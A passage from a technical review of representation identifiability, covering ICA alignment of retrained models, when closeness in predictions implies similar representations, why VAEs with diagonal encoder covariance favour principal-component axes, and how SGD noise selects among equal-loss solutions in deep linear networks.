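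A leftover rotation still mixes the coordinates, and Nelson and colleagues use ICA to remove it. They first whiten the representation, which makes its coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1 and reduces any linear ambiguity to a rotation. ICA then rotates the axes to make the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. If only one rotation does this, apart from changes in the coordinates' order and sign, two runs that agreed to within ε up to a linear map now agree coordinate by coordinate to within Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ do not depend on ε. ICA would not help in the linear example because the factors there are Gaussian.

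None of this shows that the coordinates are correct. To show that, Nelson and colleagues also assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the process turning them into observations itself nearly preserves distances, and that the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly. Sliding a white square across a black background preserves distances exactly, because each small step changes the same number of pixels. If the square's size varies too, a step changes more pixels when the square is large. With half-widths between 0.1 and 0.4, the distortion reaches a factor of 2, which is far too much for the bound to be informative.

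### Tests on autoencoders and pre-trained models

Nelson and colleagues first trained pairs of small autoencoders, with two latent variables, on images of handwritten digits. They controlled the distortion by changing the slope of the activation function, which made the networks range from strongly nonlinear to linear. As distortion fell, so did the error that remained after the best rotation of one network's latent variables onto the other's, roughly following the predicted curve. But the networks with less distortion also reconstructed the digits less well. The runs agreed best at the linear end, where the model is least plausible. An autoencoder there does much the same as PCA, and two linear coordinates are surely not the factors behind handwriting.

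They then compared pairs of larger models that others had already trained. The table gives the average distance between the two models' representations of the same input, as a fraction of the latent diameter, after different kinds of alignment. Pythia-160M is a small language model, and a masked autoencoder is a network trained to fill in hidden parts of its input.

| Pair of models | Reordering and sign flips | ICA, then reordering | Best rotation | Best linear map |
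|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, one pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, another pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

For ResNet-18, the best reordering left nearly twice the error of the best rotation, which suggests that shuffled coordinates were not the only cause of the near-zero reliability Li and Ni found. ICA, applied to each model separately, closed between 25 and 59 percent of the gap between reordering and rotation, and less than half in three of the four pairs. It therefore removes a useful part of the linear ambiguity. All the errors are in-sample, which probably understates the linear map's error the most because it has the most parameters.

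In a third experiment, Nelson and colleagues tested correctness on images with known factors by training plain autoencoders and applying ICA to the latent variables. Averaged over four data sets, modularity (the degree to which each coordinate encodes only one factor, on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.39 to 0.65. The β-VAE, a VAE variant designed for disentanglement, scored 0.59. The gain was largest on the simple synthetic scenes of Shapes3D, where modularity rose from 0.34 to 0.79. On MPI3D, a set of photographs of a real robot arm, it rose only from 0.42 to 0.44. The researchers used the known factors to choose the training settings, so the method was not fully unsupervised.

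The last experiment used cell-microscopy images, whose true factors are unknown. Nelson and colleagues wanted to separate the effects of switching off a gene from technical differences between batches. They whitened the representation of a large masked autoencoder and trained classifiers to recognize altered cells, then tested them on plates left out of training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score over six genes was 0.72 with whitening alone, 0.73 after ICA and 0.70 after a random rotation. ICA beat whitening alone for every gene. The ICA axes were somewhat more useful than the others, which is indirect evidence that they correspond to something real in the cells.

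### Models that nearly agree in their predictions

Two training runs never make exactly the same predictions, so in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether models with nearly equal predictions must have similar representations. They studied models that assign a vector f(x) to each input x and a vector g(y) to each label y, and make the probability of y given x proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Many classifiers and language models have a last layer of this form.

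A small Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is what standard training aims for, does not guarantee that two models have similar representations. In one example, a classifier's inputs form one cluster per class, arranged in a circle, and each label's vector points at its own cluster. A second model has the same clusters in a different order. Both models give nearly all the probability to the right label and differ only in how they divide the rest among the wrong ones. Lengthening the label vectors shrinks those small probabilities without moving the clusters. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linearly related, stayed at or below 0.001. Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have representations that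 no linear map relates.

Something similar happened when networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In one run, the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is a weaker case than the constructed one, because the divergence between the two models was about 1.1. The networks also had only two dimensions to arrange ten classes in.

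Nielsen and colleagues then defined a distance for which closeness between two models does imply that their representations are similar. Their log-likelihood variance distance compares logarithms of probabilities, so a change from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ counts even though it hardly affects the loss. For each label, it puts the two models' log-probabilities on a common scale and measures how much their difference varies between inputs. It then does the same for each input across labels, and takes the largest result. Two further terms, with a tiny weight, make it a proper distance. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions.

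This bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.0005 for a representation with 1,000 dimensions. For the CIFAR-10 pair, the distance had to be below 0.25 but was about 1.55. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks of several widths on synthetic data, with 20 seeds at each width. Wider networks were closer to each other in this distance and had more similar representations. The theorem does not explain why width has this effect.

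Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, later used a simpler distance, the root-mean-square difference between logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. A small logit distance also guarantees nearly linearly related representations. The divergence limits the logit distance only if no probability falls below some τ > 0, and then

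(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × divergence

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the divergence is multiplied by at least 23 million. A nearly optimal loss therefore guarantees almost nothing about the representation, and when retrained networks do agree, low loss can't be the only reason.

### What predictions reveal about a representation

Even identical predictions may not determine the representation behind them. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, considers a predictor made of a representation h and a head c that turns h(x) into a prediction. All the allowed pairs (h, c) that make the same predictions form a "fiber". The predictions determine a property of the representation exactly when that property is the same for every pair in the fiber.

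This follows almost directly from the meaning of identifiability, but it requires specifying which pairs of representation and head are allowed. If an extra coordinate q(x) is appended to the representation and the head ignores it, the predictions stay the same, but the representation now contains whatever q records. Sevetlidis did this with OfficeHome, a collection of images in several visual styles, by appending the style label. A classifier given the representation then identified the style 100 percent of the time, up from 66.7 percent. The construction guarantees this result, so the experiment illustrates the criterion but doesn't test it.

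The example is consistent with Roeder and colleagues' theorem that identical predictions determine the representation up to a linear map. Like other results of this kind, the theorem depends on which models it excludes. It requires the label vectors to span every dimension, and the ignored coordinate in the example breaks that condition.

Sevetlidis also treats optimizers, initialization and early stopping as possible selection rules. If a rule always picks the same pair from a fiber, that pair's properties are well defined, but they are properties of the predictor together with the rule. In the notation above, they describe T(D, s, c) and may change with c. Sevetlidis trained ten seeds with each of several methods on Waterbirds, a data set of birds against water or land backgrounds, and matched the methods on performance. Ordinary training reached 87.7 percent accuracy with an effective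 rank (roughly, the number of dimensions actually used) of 35.7, while training with a narrow bottleneck reached 88.3 percent with an effective rank of 1.9. Even between seeds of ordinary training, the effective rank had a standard deviation of 18.9.

### A theory that includes training

Identifiability theorems usually assume unlimited data and perfect optimization. In the 2025 paper *Position*, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues propose extending the theory beyond these assumptions for self-supervised learning, in which a network derives its training targets from unlabelled data.

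Their main example is SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. Theorists proved that its loss is lowest when the network recovers the latent variables up to a simple transformation. The proof assumes that the latent variables are spread evenly over a sphere, and that altering an image shifts them without favouring any direction. Heavy cropping, which is crucial to the method's success, does not fit these assumptions. The theory also does not explain dimensional collapse, where a trained network loses some of the latent information.

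Reizinger and colleagues call the wider theory Singular Identifiability Theory, after singular learning theory, which extended learning theory to deal with the symmetries of neural networks. The new theory would cover finite data, batch size, the speed and course of training, architecture, initialization and optimizers. It would therefore describe what T returns from a real data set in a limited time, as well as which representations minimize the loss. They hope it would explain when different networks learn similar representations (the Platonic Representation Hypothesis) and give practitioners better advice than trial and error.

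They argue for including the course of training because tiny differences in loss can separate very different models. In "grokking", the training loss levels off long before the network finds a solution that generalizes. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) gives a later example. It proves identifiability for another self-supervised method but notes that its theorems "characterize the optimum, not the trajectory". In its experiments, recovery of the latent variables rose slowly and then jumped to its final level within a few hundred steps. The timing of the jump varied considerably between seeds in some configurations, and in one large configuration recovery did not reach the chosen threshold in 20,000 steps. Stopping a run before the jump would give a poor representation even though the theorem about the optimum is true.

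Singular Identifiability Theory does not exist yet. Reizinger and colleagues call it "an umbrella term for a future theory" and list gaps and research questions. They leave open how much data is enough, which features of architecture and data are necessary for identifiability, how initialization affects convergence speed, and why networks sometimes recover factors that no theorem covers.

A completed theory of this kind could prove that a procedure is reproducible. Reizinger and colleagues also ask for more realistic models of how the data arose, but by the two-worlds argument, the theory could prove the procedure correct only if its model were true.

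## How the VAE objective picks axes that the likelihood leaves free

VAEs trained on simple images often learn latent axes that line up with factors such as position and size. This is surprising because the standard Gaussian prior is round and the likelihood is the same for every orientation of the axes. In 2019, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the alignment to a restriction on the encoder. For each observation, the encoder outputs a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix, so the noise in each latent coordinate is independent of the noise in the others. They call the alignment an accident because they assume that researchers adopted this restriction for computational convenience.

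### Rotating the encoder and decoder together

For any encoder and decoder, we can multiply every latent vector by a rotation matrix U after encoding and by Uᵀ before decoding. With a standard Gaussian prior, the reconstructions and p(x) stay the same, as in the earlier rotation example.

The rotation also leaves the gap between log p(x) and the ELBO unchanged. This gap is the divergence of q(z|x) from the true posterior p(z|x), and the rotation turns both distributions by the same amount. The ELBO is therefore the same for every rotation, if the model allows the rotated encoder.

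A diagonal covariance usually prevents the encoder from matching a rotation of the latent space. Suppose an encoder has variance 0.01 in one coordinate and 0.25 in the other. After a 45-degree rotation, both variances are 0.13 and the covariance between the coordinates has size 0.12. A diagonal encoder has to set that covariance to zero, so it can only approximate the rotated distribution. Its divergence from the posterior grows and the ELBO falls, although p(x) is the same. If the two variances had been equal, the covariance would have stayed zero and the rotation would not have changed the ELBO.

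### What the encoder's noise costs

To find which orientation gives the highest ELBO, Rolínek and colleagues started from the loss that programs actually minimize. For a diagonal Gaussian encoder with means μⱼ and variances σⱼ², the divergence from the prior is

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

Trained VAEs tend to split their latent coordinates into active and passive ones. Active coordinates have little noise and carry information about the image. Passive coordinates stay close to the prior whatever the image is, and the decoder doesn't use them. For an active coordinate, σⱼ² is negligible next to −log σⱼ², so one can drop it from the formula. On five data sets, the simplified formula came within 3 percent of the exact one early in training and stayed there for at least 90 percent of the training time.

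The reconstruction error also has two parts, one from decoding the mean and one from the encoder's noise. A small noise vector ε changes the output by about Jε, where J is the decoder's Jacobian. Column cⱼ of the Jacobian gives the direction and speed in which the output moves when latent coordinate j changes. Because the noise is independent in each coordinate, the expected squared error is

noise cost = ‖c₁‖²σ₁² + … + ‖c_d‖²σ_d²

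Less noise would lower this reconstruction error, but it would raise the divergence from the prior through the −log σⱼ² terms. Rolínek and colleagues therefore hold the sum of those terms fixed, so the encoder can reduce the noise in one coordinate only by increasing it in another. With two coordinates, this fixes the product σ₁σ₂. The remaining question is which rotation of the latent space gives the lowest reconstruction error when the encoder chooses the best noise levels under this constraint.

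### A decoder with two latent variables

Their example is the linear decoder

(x, y) ↦ (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y)

Its columns are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), with squared lengths 50 and 3, so the noise penalty is 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ². For a fixed product σₓσᵧ, this sum is lowest when its two terms are equal. The variance of y should therefore be about 17 times that of x, which affects the output much more. The penalty is then 2√(50 × 3) σₓσᵧ, or about 24.5σₓσᵧ.

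Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees, with the decoder undoing the rotation, replaces the two columns with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The squared lengths are now 22.5 and 30.5, which still add up to 53, but their product has risen from 150 to 686. The minimum damage from the noise is now 2√(22.5 × 30.5), or about 52.4, more than twice what it was before the rotation. The means still carry the same information, but both coordinates now matter too much for the encoder to save precision on either one.

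The original decoder doesn't quite minimize the loss either, because the inner product of its columns is 4 − 3 − 5 = −4, so they are not perpendicular. In their supplementary material, Rolínek and colleagues prove that the product of the column lengths is at least the product of the singular values (the factors by which the decoder stretches its perpendicular principal directions), and that the two are equal only when the columns are perpendicular. Here the product of the singular values is √(50 × 3 − 4²) = √134, so the lowest loss over all rotations is 2√134, or about 23.2.

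| Rotation of the latent space | Squared column lengths | Size of the inner product | Lowest noise cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 and 3 | 4 | 24.5 |
| 45 degrees | 30.5 and 22.5 | 23.5 | 52.4 |
| About 5 degrees | 50.3 and 2.7 | 0 | 23.2 |

If x and y were the ground-truth factors, the cheapest axes would be 5 degrees away from them.

Rolínek and colleagues extend the argument to nonlinear decoders by treating the decoder as linear near each data point. In their main theorem, they prove that every local minimum of the loss due to noise is global, and that every minimum has perpendicular Jacobian columns at every data point. The theorem allows each point its own rotation and noise levels, even if no single network could produce them all. It therefore identifies the solutions that minimize this loss but doesn't prove that training reaches them.

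### Removing the restriction

If the diagonal covariance causes the alignment, an encoder with a full covariance matrix should lose it. Rolínek and colleagues tested this on dSprites, mainly with the β-VAE, which multiplies the divergence from the prior by a constant β (here 4). Their disentanglement score resembles MIG, but it is based on how well a simple predictor guesses each factor from each coordinate. They also measured how far the decoder's columns were from perpendicular, where 0 means exactly perpendicular and an untrained random decoder scores 1.86.

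| Model | Disentanglement score | Distance from orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal covariance | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Standard VAE, diagonal covariance | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE, full covariance | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 1.73 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 1.62 |

With a full covariance matrix, the β-VAE did little better than an autoencoder with no noise. This is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence that it finds the right factors, because even the best average was only a third of the maximum.

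VAEs do not appear to disentangle just because the prior's coordinates are independent, which is a common alternative explanation. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) tested this explanation by replacing the diagonal Gaussian encoder with a normalizing flow, a flexible distribution built from invertible transformations, while keeping the prior, the rest of the architecture and the training the same. A flow can match the prior more closely, so disentanglement should have improved if independence were enough. Instead, the average MIG over ten seeds fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites and from 0.23 to 0.06 on Shapes3D.

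The mechanism cannot choose between rotations when two columns are perpendicular and equally long, because they remain so after any rotation and the noise penalty stays the same. Rolínek and colleagues checked this with points spread evenly over a rectangle and mapped linearly into three dimensions. When one side was 1.5 times as long as the other, the disentanglement score was 0.98. It fell to 0.76 at a ratio of 1.2 and to 0.51 with equal sides, where different restarts gave arbitrarily rotated axes. Linear ICA could have found the sides of the square, but the β-VAE failed because its axes depend on differences in variance.

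### Linear VAEs find principal components

For a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder, one can work out the optimum exactly, as Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, did. The decoder computes Wz plus a constant, and the model adds independent noise of variance σ² to each measurement. The true posterior then has covariance

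σ²(WᵀW + σ²I)⁻¹

This matrix is diagonal exactly when the columns of W are perpendicular. A diagonal encoder can match the true posterior only in that case, and the ELBO then equals the log-likelihood. The maximum-likelihood solutions are all rotations of each other, and in those with perpendicular columns, each column is a scaled principal component of the data. If the singular values all differ, this solution is unique up to the order and sign of its columns.

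Lucas and colleagues also proved that the ELBO adds no local maxima to those of the likelihood. Whenever the columns are not perpendicular, some tiny rotation raises the ELBO while the likelihood stays fixed. On 1,000 images of handwritten digits, their linear VAEs reached ELBOs practically equal to the maximum likelihood. With a nonlinear encoder, unique axes and the absence of extra maxima are no longer guaranteed in general.

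The linear result applies directly to the model x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂, x₂ = z₂. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, gives a formula for how much a diagonal encoder loses compared with a full one:

Δ = ½ [Σⱼ log Pⱼⱼ − log det P], where P = I + JᵀJ/σ²

The table shows this loss for the three solutions compared earlier and for the principal components, when the observation noise is very small. All four have the same likelihood.

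| Latent variables | Squared column lengths | Size of the inner product | Loss in the ELBO per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| z, the ground-truth factors | 4 and 2 | 2 | 0.35 |
| u, rotated by 45 degrees | 5 and 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| w, rotated by about 27 degrees | 5.2 and 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Principal components | 5.24 and 0.76 | 0 | 0 |

The ground-truth factors have the lowest ELBO of the four. A perfectly trained linear VAE would always return the principal components, with the same 32-degree error as PCA.

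The choice of units also affects which axes the objective picks. Recording x₂ in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies it by 10. The columns become (2, 0) and (1, 10), which are nearly perpendicular, and the principal components lie only about 1.2 degrees from the ground-truth factors. Neither the factors nor the process has changed. The units matter because the model assumes equal noise in every measurement, whatever its units.

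Images involve similar choices. In Kalinin's calculations with simple shapes, blurring all the images before comparing them changed whether a rare shape got its own region of the latent space. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) concludes that the principal directions of the training data determine what a VAE disentangles. Zietlow and colleagues had tested this dependence in 2021 by altering data sets. The 2026 paper also finds that, for natural images, the latent spaces of several model families share a colour subspace. This subspace aligns with the axes that image statistics would predict, one for brightness and two for opposing colours.

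### The gap as a penalty

Independent mechanism analysis (IMA), Gresele and colleagues' criterion for nonlinear ICA, also requires perpendicular columns. *Embrace the Gap* (Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) connected IMA to the VAE objective by studying nonlinear VAEs whose decoder noise is close to zero.

Their argument has two steps. As the noise shrinks, the mean of the best encoder approaches the inverse of the decoder and its variance goes to zero. The ELBO then approaches

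log p(x) − [Σₖ log ‖cₖ‖ − log |det J|]

The bracket compares the product of the column lengths with the factor by which the decoder locally scales volume. It is zero when the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. For the ground-truth factors in the linear example, it equals log √8 − log 2, which is the 0.35 in the table. A VAE in this regime therefore maximizes the likelihood with a penalty on decoders that violate IMA. The gap between the ELBO and the likelihood is normally considered a defect, but here it selects the axes.

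The result assumes that the observation has as many dimensions as the latent space, which is untrue of images, and that the encoder can represent any function. Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, reports errors in the proof. One step uses the inequality |‖a‖² − ‖b‖²| ≤ ‖a − b‖², which fails for a = 3 and b = 2, where the left side is 5 and the right side is 1. The formula may still be right, since it agrees with the exact calculation in the linear case. Reizinger and colleagues also checked it numerically by fixing a decoder that violates IMA and training only the encoder. As they reduced the noise, the ELBO approached the penalized likelihood rather than the ordinary one.

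Reizinger and colleagues also tested whether the penalty helps to recover the ground-truth factors. On synthetic data that satisfied IMA, recovery improved as the decoder noise fell. When they added a linear map that broke the condition, recovery worsened. On images of simple sprites, the best VAE's latent variables had correlations of 0.93 to 0.996 with horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. But they had left out shape and rotation as problematic, and had chosen these images because earlier work suggested that the images approximately satisfy IMA. They suspect that this choice explains their success, and that the data sets used by Locatello and colleagues did not satisfy IMA.

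When the true process has perpendicular columns, other solutions may have them too. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be described by its distances along two sides of the field, x and y, or by its distance r and angle θ from a central point. Increasing r moves the ball outwards and changing θ moves it at right angles to that, so both descriptions satisfy IMA. Buchholz and colleagues proved only local identifiability for this class of decoders, meaning roughly that one can't move continuously from the true solution to another with the same data distribution.

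Further assumptions can rule out the more distant rival solutions. Simon and colleagues proved that generators with perpendicular columns are fully identifiable if the factors are independent, at most one factor is Gaussian, and the columns' directions meet an extra condition on how they vary. Their second theorem allows dependent factors, as long as every combination of values can occur. In 720 runs with normalizing flows, models with a penalty for non-perpendicular columns recovered the factors far better than models without one, although both fitted the data equally well. All the data came from generators with perpendicular columns, so the runs tested the theorems but not whether natural images satisfy their conditions.

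### Allen's two conditions

Allen defines disentanglement through the distribution of the data. A decoder with d latent variables traces out a d-dimensional surface in the space of possible observations. The model is disentangled, in Allen's sense, if the probability density on that surface is a product of d one-dimensional densities, each belonging to the curve that one latent coordinate traces. Allen proved that this happens if and only if the decoder satisfies two conditions:

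- **C1:** the columns of its Jacobian are perpendicular.
- **C2:** the length of each column depends only on its own coordinate, so ∂‖cᵢ‖/∂zⱼ = 0 whenever i ≠ j.

In the example of the ball on the field, polar coordinates satisfy C1 but violate C2, because the same small change in θ moves the ball further when r is larger. The coordinates x and y satisfy both conditions, because a given change in either one moves the ball the same distance wherever it is.

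To explain why VAEs approach these conditions, Allen uses an exact identity for the best Gaussian encoder. The inverse of its covariance matrix equals the identity matrix plus

(1/βσ²) × average of [JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH]

where d(z) is the decoder's output, H contains its second derivatives and the average is over the encoder's noise. The identity suggests that a diagonal covariance pushes this average towards a diagonal matrix. But an average can be diagonal when the individual matrices are not, and the two terms in the bracket can cancel. Allen therefore assumes that both terms are diagonal at every point near the encoded mean. From this, C1 follows exactly and C2 to a first approximation. According to Allen, these loose steps may explain why VAEs disentangle so inconsistently.

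The identity also suggests why a larger β helps. Raising β has the same effect as assuming noisier observations, which widens the encoder's distributions, so the pressure acts over larger regions that overlap more. In Allen's experiments on dSprites, disentanglement broadly increased with β for diagonal covariances but showed no clear trend for full ones. The first-derivative term became more diagonal than the second-derivative term, so the evidence is stronger for C1 than for C2.

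Allen's identifiability theorem for nonlinear VAEs assumes that the true generator and the learned decoder both satisfy C1 and C2 and produce the same density on the same surface. Under these assumptions, the learned axes match the ground-truth factors up to order and sign. The proof uses the logarithm of the density, which is a sum of terms that each depend on one factor, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal along the true directions. These directions are the eigenvectors of that matrix, and the density alone determines them if the eigenvalues differ. Requiring different eigenvalues excludes cases like the square, where nothing distinguishes one direction from another.

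Together, C1 and C2 are very restrictive. Under them, one can stretch each latent coordinate separately so that every column has length 1, and the generator then preserves all small distances. The data surface must therefore be flat in the sense that a rolled sheet of paper is, unlike a sphere. The restriction is even tighter when there are as many measurements as factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that a map that preserves small distances between spaces of equal dimension can only rotate, reflect and shift. The true generator could then only stretch each factor separately and rotate the result, so the mixture would be barely nonlinear.

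Images leave more room to satisfy the conditions, but simple ones can still violate them. The earlier white square, which can move and change size, is an example if its edges are slightly blurred. Moving it brightens one edge and darkens the opposite one, while enlarging it brightens all four. These changes are perpendicular, so C1 holds, but the effect of a step depends on the square's size, which violates C2. Position and size are among the factors of dSprites, so the theorem does not strictly cover even this standard test.

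### Whether this answers the impossibility theorem

In the linear example, z and its rotations have equal likelihoods but different ELBOs. The bias is thus in the objective, and any optimizer that finds the maximum of the ELBO will return the same axes. The optimizer still affects how quickly training reaches them. In Allen's linear experiments, models with diagonal covariances took noticeably longer to learn their parameters because the axes still had to rotate into position.

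In one of Allen's experiments on dSprites, however, training with β = 0.001 throughout gave sharp reconstructions but poor disentanglement, while starting at β = 1 and gradually lowering it to 0.001 gave sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement. Both runs ended with the same objective, so the path of training must have contributed to the result.

This is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, because the two-worlds argument covers the whole training procedure, including the diagonal covariance. Allen's nonlinear theorem rules out the world with rotated factors by assuming that the true generator satisfies C1 and C2. This is the kind of assumption about the data that Locatello and colleagues said success would require.

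Allen's theorem for linear VAEs differs in that it does not assume C1. The true decoder may be any matrix W = USVᵀ with distinct singular values, where V is a rotation of the latent space. Allen can still conclude that a linear VAE identifies the "ground-truth independent components" because Allen's notion of identification does not require recovering V. With a Gaussian prior, V has no effect on p(x), so Allen calls it "immaterial".

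In the running example, this changes which factors should be recovered. The data were generated from z₁ and z₂, but Allen's theorem is about recovering the principal components, which mix the two. A representation consisting of z₁ and z₂ would not count as disentangled under Allen's definition, because its decoder columns are not perpendicular.

This choice is reasonable for someone who only wants to compress the data or generate similar samples. They lose nothing by it, because a Gaussian cloud has no visible axes except those of its ellipse. But V matters when someone changes one factor and leaves the others alone. Raising z₁ by 1 moves the measurements by (2, 0), whereas moving along a principal component changes both x₁ and x₂. An experimenter who can change z₁ directly would notice the difference, even though passive observations alone cannot reveal it. For this reason *DSReg* (2026),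 a paper on models that learn the state of an environment, takes the opposite view to Allen. It warns that an unknown rotation mixes the variables and can silently break later uses of the representation, and it adds an assumption about the dependency structure to remove the rotation.

Simon and colleagues redefine the target more openly. They argue that perpendicular influence on the observations is part of what makes something a concept, and present their theorems as a challenge to the impossibility result. Accepting their definition rules out the rotated alternatives, but it doesn't show that the factors people name have this property. Kalinin gives a case where they might not. Storing a class label along a coordinate that already represents continuous variation can increase a VAE's loss less than activating another coordinate. The representation is then locally orthogonal, but one axis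 mixes two factors.

The conditions are at least partly testable. C1 and C2 together imply a flat data surface, so measurable curvature would rule out any generator that satisfies both. A flat surface would not confirm the conditions, because a generator with rotated factors can produce the same surface with the same density.

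## How gradient descent chooses among solutions with equal loss

The ELBO distinguishes between rotated solutions, but many other losses have the same value for infinitely many settings of the weights. The result of training then depends on the initial weights and how the optimizer updates them. Implicit regularization is a preference among equal-loss solutions that comes from the optimizer rather than the loss.

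### Two weights whose product must be 1

The smallest example is a network with one input x, one hidden unit and no nonlinearity. The hidden value is ax and the output is abx. If the output should equal the input, the loss is

L = ½(ab − 1)²

The loss is zero at (1, 1), at (2, 0.5) and everywhere else on the curve ab = 1. All these solutions compute the same function, but their hidden values differ.

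Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It changes a at the rate −(ab − 1)b and b at the rate −(ab − 1)a, so

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2ab(ab − 1) + 2ab(ab − 1) = 0

The difference of the squares, a² − b², never changes during training. A run that starts at (2, 0.1) has a difference of 3.99, and it ends at about (2.06, 0.49), the only point with positive weights that has the same difference and satisfies ab = 1. A run that starts at (0.1, 2) ends at about (0.49, 2.06). Both runs fit perfectly, and the starting weights alone determine which solution each one reaches.

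Weight decay, a small penalty on the size of the weights, removes this dependence. With the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²), the difference between a² and b² shrinks at rate 2λ. For λ = 0.01, both runs end at a = b = 0.995. As λ goes to zero, the endpoint approaches (1, 1), which has the smallest weights of any perfect solution.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes finite steps on randomly chosen examples, can have the same effect without any penalty. Suppose the input is always 1 and the target in each step is 1 + ε, where ε is fresh random noise. Let r = ab − 1 − ε be the error and η the learning rate, which sets the step size. One step replaces a with a − ηrb and b with b − ηra. Multiplying out gives

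new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (a² − b²)

Without noise, the error soon vanishes and the difference stops shrinking. Starting from (2, 0.1) with η = 0.01, it falls by less than 0.1 percent over the whole run. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the error never vanishes, the difference halves about every 6,900 steps, and both runs drift towards (1, 1). With a learning rate ten times smaller, the drift takes 100 times as many steps. SGD with a tiny learning rate therefore behaves like gradient flow for a while but ends at a different solution.

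### A theorem about deep linear networks

A theorem by Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, extends this effect to networks with many layers. They study what they call an embedded deep linear network:

f(x) = M_O W_D ⋯ W₁ M_I x

Training changes the D matrices W. The invertible matrices M_I and M_O stay fixed and stand for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks may differ in depth, width and fixed matrices. They may also receive the same data in different forms, Z_A x and Z_B x, where Z_A and Z_B are invertible. This roughly models one network trained on captions and another trained on the images. Both networks have the same labels, y = Vx + ε, where ε is random noise.

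Two layers are aligned if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

h_A(x)·h_A(x′) = c h_B(x)·h_B(x′)

with a single constant c. This holds exactly when one layer's representation is a rotated or reflected and rescaled copy of the other's.

Minimizing the loss does not ensure alignment. For any invertible matrix T, replacing W_i with T⁻¹W_i and W_{i+1} with W_{i+1}T leaves the product and the loss unchanged, just as doubling a and halving b does in the small example. But it multiplies the hidden representation between the two matrices by T⁻¹, which changes its inner products unless T only rotates and rescales. Almost all pairs of global minima therefore have hidden representations that are not aligned.

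SGD distinguishes between these minima because its steps are finite and noisy. To describe this, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, looked for a modified loss on which many tiny steps have the same effect as one real step on the original loss. To first order in the learning rate, it is

F = L + (η/4) × average of ‖∇ℓ‖²

where ℓ is the loss on one batch. At a minimum of L the average gradient is zero, but noisy labels keep the gradients of individual batches from vanishing. In the two-weight example, the extra term is proportional to a² + b² along the curve of perfect solutions, which is why SGD drifts to (1, 1).

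Minimizing the extra term over all choices of T gives a balance condition for each pair of adjacent layers. For two layers, with the fixed matrices left out, it is

W₁Σ_xW₁ᵀ / Tr Σ_x = W₂ᵀΣ_εW₂ / Tr Σ_ε

Σ_x describes how the inputs vary, Σ_ε describes how the label noise varies, and Tr adds up the variances. The left side of the equation measures variation in the hidden layer's activity, and the right side measures variation in the error signals that training sends back to that layer. The equation and the requirement W₂W₁ = V together determine the hidden representation up to a rotation.

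Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1, and the labels are x₁ and x₂ with equal noise added to each. Network A receives (x₁, x₂), and network B receives (x₁, 10x₂), as in the earlier switch from centimetres to millimetres. The balance condition requires x₁ and x₂ to have the same weight in each network's hidden layer, so B's first layer has to undo the factor of 10. Both hidden layers end up representing (x₁, x₂), up to rotation and scale.

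By the theorem, every hidden layer of one network is aligned with every hidden layer of the other at the global minima of F as η goes to zero. Part of this agreement is less impressive than it sounds because, as Ziyin and Chuang note, the intermediate weight matrices become rotations, so those layers do little computation. Ziyin and colleagues trained two six-layer networks on handwritten digits that had gone through different random transformations. Every pair of layers became aligned, both in linear networks and in networks with a tanh nonlinearity.

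### Six ways to break the alignment

The theorem describes the minima of the modified loss and does not prove that SGD reaches them. It assumes squared error, layers at least as wide as the rank of V, label noise that varies in every output direction, and no weight decay. The noise must also be independent of the input, so the network's remaining errors must be pure noise. If the labels depend on the input in a way that a linear network can't express, the errors depend on the input too, and the proof fails. Ziyin and Chuang mention this in a footnote, but it severely limits the theorem's application to natural data.

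They then list six other ways to lose perfect alignment.

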